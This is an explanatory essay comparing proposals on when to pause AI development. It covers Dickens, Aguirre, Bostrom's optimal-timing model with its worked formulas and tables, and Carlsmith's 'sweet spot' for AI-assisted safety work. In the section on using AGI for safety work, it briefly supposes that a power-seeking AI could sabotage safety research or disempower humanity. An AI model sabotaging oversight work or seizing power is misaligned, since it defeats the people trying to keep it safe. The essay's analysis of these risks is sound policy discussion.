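In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace lists the usual reasons for pausing later and finds them all questionable. One is that researchers would have the most advanced AI possible to help with safety work during the pause. Another is that the world might tolerate only a few months of pausing, which it should not waste. The others are that a pause that seemed pointless might turn the public against later safety measures, and that current models are not dangerous yet.

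In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that waiting would also make a pause harder to achieve. By "human level" he means AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people, a higher standard than DeepMind's median person. Such AI would be extremely profitable, so companies and their lobbyists would fight a pause much harder.

AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research. Dickens expects it to help more with capabilities, because progress there is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could use AI to do what once took a team of PhDs, governments would struggle to find secret projects.

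Dickens also distrusts the judgement of a developer that plans to race ahead and stop at the last minute. Stopping would certainly lose the developer profit, while continuing would only risk catastrophe, so it would be under great pressure to believe that the danger was small. Finally, AI that could replace human labour might change society so much that earlier plans would no longer work.

The point about secret research is the best supported, because AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026. As Dickens says, the point about judgement applies mainly to a company that stops alone. A binding law would largely avoid that problem.

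Dickens notes, as a counterpoint, that the public already dislikes AI and that anger over lost jobs might create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes this happens but does not think the possibility justifies waiting. Anger over jobs might also lead to the wrong policy, since a government could satisfy workers by restricting AI in offices and factories while laboratories continued to build more capable systems.

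In practice, stopping before AGI and stopping at AGI may happen at nearly the same time. Dickens admits that by the time governments are ready to pause, "as soon as possible" might mean at human level. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, a treaty negotiated from scratch would probably come too late to stop development much before then.

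### Could tools provide most of the benefits?

Aguirre would stop development before AGI, perhaps for a very long time. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that people would lose surprisingly little by relying on Tool AI, which lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Narrow systems can already be superhuman at their tasks, and developers could combine limited systems into a more capable one that people still supervise. Aguirre reasons that we can give powerful tools to the nuclear physicists and medical researchers we already have instead of building a million artificial geniuses.

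He accepts that waiting would delay cures for diseases, and he considers this a real loss. But he thinks almost everyone would still get the benefits if people waited until they could build AGI safely, whereas rushing could destroy everything.

"Almost everyone" leaves out people who die during the wait. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), also suspects that giving up AGI would mean losing more than Aguirre hopes. If he is right, companies and governments would have a strong reason to turn their tools into agents. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

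### Reaching AGI, then pausing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on the deaths that would occur without superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today and asks what timing would give them the longest and best lives.

The simplest version assumes that superintelligence would either kill everyone or reduce the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 now. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, launching would raise life expectancy whenever

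(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that everyone dies. This is true for any x below about 97%.

If safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, it may be better to wait. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, r is 0.1054 and the best wait is

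(1/0.1054) × ln(0.2 × 0.1304 / 0.02429) ≈ 0.67 years

or eight months. The risk would still be 18.6% at that point. Another year of research would save about 1.9% of people from a failed launch, but about 2% would die of ordinary causes when they could have survived a launch.

In Bostrom's calculation, the best wait before launch is short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year and 9.4 years if it falls by 10%. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best because waiting reduces the risk so little.

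### The two-phase model

A more detailed version divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and phase 2 is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment. Researchers can study only weaker systems in phase 1, but in phase 2 they can examine the AGI itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

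One of Bostrom's scenarios begins with AGI already available. The risk that everyone dies falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A starting risk of 50% would fall to 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. By his calculation, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the yearly decline slows from 25% to 5%, and leaves a 26% risk.

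If AGI is still some years away, the best plan in the model can also be to reach it sooner and then pause, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would normally take five years and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

All these results rely on assumed rates of safety progress. The windfall is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Bostrom also deliberately avoids defining AGI and superintelligence precisely, so his model treats the system that researchers study as the one they later launch. If a superintelligence behaved differently from the earlier AGI, some of what researchers learned from the AGI might not apply, and the risk of the next step would fall more slowly than in the scenario.

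### Using AGI for safety work

Carlsmith gives a related reason to concentrate restraint near the AGI level. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety work but cannot take power from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. AIs could then test other AIs, find security flaws, help monitor an international agreement, and do much of the research on making later systems safe. If people can restrain capability for only a limited time, Carlsmith suggests using that time in the sweet spot, because less capable AI can't help as much and more capable AI could disempower everyone.

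There may be no stage at which AI is good enough to transform safety research but unable to take over, or companies might pass through that stage in weeks. People might also fail to tell good safety research from bad, and a power-seeking AI could sabotage the work. The quality of the research is a concern too, since METR found that none of the AI evaluations that models designed for it in 2026 were useful.

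Carlsmith does not think the case for saving restraint until the sweet spot is conclusive. Governments might get better at restraint with practice, so an early pause could make a later one easier. He also thinks people are right to doubt developers who race toward danger and promise to stop at the last moment. Dickens makes a similar objection.

A hold at the AGI level would have to leave AGIs enough computing power for safety research while keeping them from doing research that improves AI capabilities, but the two kinds of research are hard to separate.

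### The case for not stopping

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. This would be true even if new treatments took a decade to reach everyone, because each year of delay would make the rollout finish a year later. A long hold would also leave the world exposed for longer to wars, pandemics and the misuse of existing AI, some of which a safe superintelligence might prevent.

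Someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly safe has a strong reason not to stop. In Bostrom's two-phase model without safety tests, if the risk of launching today is 1% and the death rate doesn't fall, then in all eight scenarios it is best to launch as soon as AGI is available. Someone who holds this view would disagree with Dickens and Aguirre mainly about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Carlsmith objects to people who admit that slowing down might be the only way for humanity to survive but still oppose it, and he says their plan for that case amounts to dying.

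Another reason not to stop is that a hold might soon fail, because better methods would let developers who defied it do more with few chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a developer with a hundredth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in about 4.5 years. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would take about 2.6 years.

Progress might slow during a hold, because fewer people would work on capabilities and they would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. A few years might be long enough for the pauses in Bostrom's two-phase example, but not for relying on tools permanently. If a hold failed after democracies had given up their lead, an authoritarian state might be the first to build superintelligence.

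### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Vague rules could add paperwork without improving safety. A national ban could push the work into other countries, and an exemption for national security could push it into the military. A pause could also cause a recession, start a conflict over accusations of cheating, lead to a more totalitarian government or create an overhang.

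The danger depends on who imposes the pause:

- **A leading company** could use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new agency, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. But Bostrom notes that leads in AI currently last only a few months.
- **A single government** could keep a pause in place for longer, but would be more likely to make it too long or too bureaucratic.
- **An international ban** could prevent work from simply moving abroad. But if every country enforced it strictly, AI development would have nowhere to continue, and the ban might become permanent.

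A temporary ban could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Leaders who were neither old nor ill might always prefer to wait a few more decades, and their successors might feel the same. Rivalry would probably prevent this if several countries were free to go ahead, but a single international body could postpone the launch indefinitely.

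These warnings are useful for choosing between kinds of pause, but they don't show that not pausing is safer. Unrestricted development could also lead to militarised AI, conflict between states and a dangerous concentration of power.

### Whose lives count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's decision to consider only people now alive. He points out that this is out of character for Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Häggström also argues that Bostrom's model leaves out what people want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

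Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and stresses that his results alone do not support any particular policy. A defender of the paper adds, in a LessWrong discussion, that governments usually decide on the basis of even narrower interests than those of everyone alive. That may be true, but it is a weak reason to ignore future generations when the decision could prevent them from existing.

Bostrom's simplest calculation has a problem even if we consider only people now alive. He says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the fraction of people who die. On that reading, the calculation would favour killing 96% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would accept that, so the calculation leaves out something people care about a great deal.

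The death rate affects the results even more. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because the average person has about 40 years left. Carlsmith uses the current rate of about 0.75%, which is roughly what Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. Carlsmith's rate is better for pauses of a few years, because most people alive are fairly young and most of their deaths are decades away.

Carlsmith suggests applying similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. He puts the risk of a civilisation-ending disaster unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. The table shows how these rates would change the result of Bostrom's formula if the risk from superintelligence started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year. The last row assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove the other dangers.

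| What people lose by waiting | Yearly loss | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Lives, at the current death rate | 0.75% | 11 years |
| Humanity's future, from other disasters | 0.1% | 29 years |

The 11-year figure is slightly too high, because today's population would grow older during the wait. The lower death rate also lengthens the best pause in the two-phase example with a starting risk of 50%, from 1.3 years to 6.3 if future years count as much as present ones.

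Bostrom's preference for short pauses is therefore much less robust than his many tables make it look. Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for at least several years. But he rejects the view that even a very small risk justifies waiting as long as it takes, since other dangers continue in the meantime.

The best timing also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long wait, while a healthy young person can wait longer. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch sooner. If living past 70 adds little value, however, society should launch later, because the young have much more to lose than the old. Bostrom rejects that premise, partly because superintelligence might restore old people to full health.

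### What if AGI brought the cures?

The case for superintelligence is weaker if AGI, or even Tool AI, can provide most of the medical benefits. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years, and the highest acceptable risk is 97%. If AGI alone raised it to 700 years, that limit would fall to 50%.

Bostrom tests this possibility in the two-phase model by letting the death rate fall to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists. The table gives the best pauses from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when AGI is already available. Most columns discount future years by 3% a year. The last uses 1.5%, which gives more weight to the distant future.

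| Starting risk | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Same fall, lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |

A long hold would therefore make much more sense if AGI brought the cures, especially if the starting risk was high. Even then, Bostrom finds that launching superintelligence could eventually be right, because it might also make life much better.

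Bostrom considers such a rapid fall in deaths unlikely, because new medicines need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden rise is more likely, since systems near the AGI level could help people make biological weapons or contribute to a major war. But waiting could be justified even before the cures arrive. If people were confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years.

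The possible medical benefits favour holding at AGI over stopping earlier if AGI would do much more for medicine than narrower tools could. If Aguirre is right that such tools can do most of what AGI could, stopping before AGI would give people similar benefits with less danger.

### What would end the hold?

Dickens argues about when a pause should begin but gives no condition for ending it. Aguirre would wait until people can build AGI that is guaranteed to be safe and beneficial. For a limited autonomous system, he defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure, with a good reason to believe it. Ideally, the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that people can always shut the system down. Researchers can currently prove such properties only for quite short programs, but he hopes AI will help prove them for larger ones.

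Häggström sets a political condition, the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban. Like the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires, majority consent would be hard to measure, especially in countries without free elections.

In Bostrom's model, the pause should end when the gain from another year of research no longer exceeds the loss from waiting, not at a fixed level of safety. In his version with safety tests, nobody knows the true risk at the start. It could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. The first test takes place after about two months, when research has reduced the average to 40%. A system with a 40% risk has a 40% chance of failing, so even a dangerous system often passes. Passing lowers the average to 24%, and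 failing raises it to 64%.

Developers would then launch early if the system kept passing the tests and wait longer if it kept failing. In the scenario where AGI is already available, the average pause is 1.4 years for systems whose risk started at 1% and 7.3 years for those that started at 80%. The tests reduce the average risk at launch only slightly, from 22.9% to 20.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes they are infrequent and not very sensitive.

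Carlsmith would have a neutral body approve development in stages. Before each step, a developer would have to give the body evidence of safety, though the body could relax its requirements if unapproved projects were catching up. This would work best within one country. Between rivals, inspectors might need to see a company's most valuable methods to judge its evidence, and those methods could leak to a competitor's secret project. By contrast, Anthropic's waiting period ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not research has made the next step safer.

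A strict condition for lifting a temporary hold could make it practically permanent. In Bostrom's two-phase scenario, reducing the risk from 20% to 1% would take about 110 years, because progress slows after the initial burst. If the risk kept falling by a tenth each year, it would take 28 years. If a government promised to lift the hold at a risk of 1%, the length of the hold would therefore depend heavily on how long safety research remained productive.
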